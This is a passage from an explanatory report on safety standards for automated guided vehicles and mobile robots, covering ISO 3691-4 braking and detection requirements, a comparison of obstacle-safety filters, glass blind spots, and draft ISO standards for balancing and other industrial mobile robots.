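The requirements cover everything from detection to braking. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition, explains that a truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person in its path. An older European standard required only that the detector generate a stop signal. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2023 edition requires brakes that can stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection. The brakes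 must also engage if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering.

TÜV Rheinland adds that the control systems for personnel detection and braking must both reach performance level d, the second highest of five levels, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. This figure covers faults in the safety system, such as a broken component, and does not measure how often a working scanner misses an obstacle. Engineers would find it very hard to show that an ordinary depth camera and a neural network meet this requirement, so they normally use certified safety scanners.

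### What a protective sensor can and cannot catch

A safety scanner that can trigger the brakes directly does not depend on the range-prediction network or the policy. The table compares it with the other designs.

| Filter | Source of obstacle data | Main sensor misses an obstacle | Network misreads a good scan or image | Policy mishandles correct distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS shield | The policy's predicted rays | not caught | not caught | often caught |
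| RoM-Nav's Poisson filter | The policy's LiDAR, without the encoder | not caught | often caught | often caught |
| Lin and colleagues' filter | LiDAR, through its own network | caught only if the policy uses another sensor | often caught | often caught |
| Safety scanner | A separate certified sensor | caught if the scanner detects the obstacle | caught within its detection zone | caught within its detection zone |

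Separate hardware can still have the same blind spots. Glass reflects very little light diffusely, so a safety scanner may miss the same glass door as the main LiDAR. The standard's detection requirements concern people, so a scanner that meets them may still miss some glass partitions or overhanging tabletops. An ultrasonic sensor would complement a laser better because it detects glass using sound.

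A pressure-sensitive bumper works on glass, but only for slow robots. With the reaction time and braking rate of the FutureRay planner, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s needs about 8 cm to stop after contact, which a soft bumper could absorb. At 1 m/s, it needs 43 cm. In one type of operating zone, TÜV Rheinland's guide also limits trucks with more than 50 cm of clearance on each side to 0.3 m/s while personnel detection is muted. They may travel at their rated speed while it is active.

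Such a zone is quite different from a furnished room. With that clearance, a robot 0.5 m wide would need a passage wider than 1.5 m. ISO 3691-4 also requires operators to prepare the zones where trucks drive, and it excludes areas open to the public.

### Robots that fall when the power stops

Brakes that engage when the power fails suit a four-wheeled truck, but a robot that has to balance may still fall. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes industrial robots with actively controlled stability. BSI also notes in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218, the existing standard for industrial robots, does not address the risks of a robot moving around.

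The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. Its title is *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, and it covers four-legged, two-legged and wheeled balancing robots. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation had begun. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that started on January 9, 2026. A second part of the standard will cover how companies integrate these robots into their workplaces.

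ISO is also preparing a standard for other industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1 (*Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*), which excludes trucks and balancing robots. The standard was still a working draft in June 2026.

Even when ISO 25785-1 is finished, it will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it will not cover a four-legged robot in a furnished flat. ISO points to other standards for such robots, including ISO 13482.
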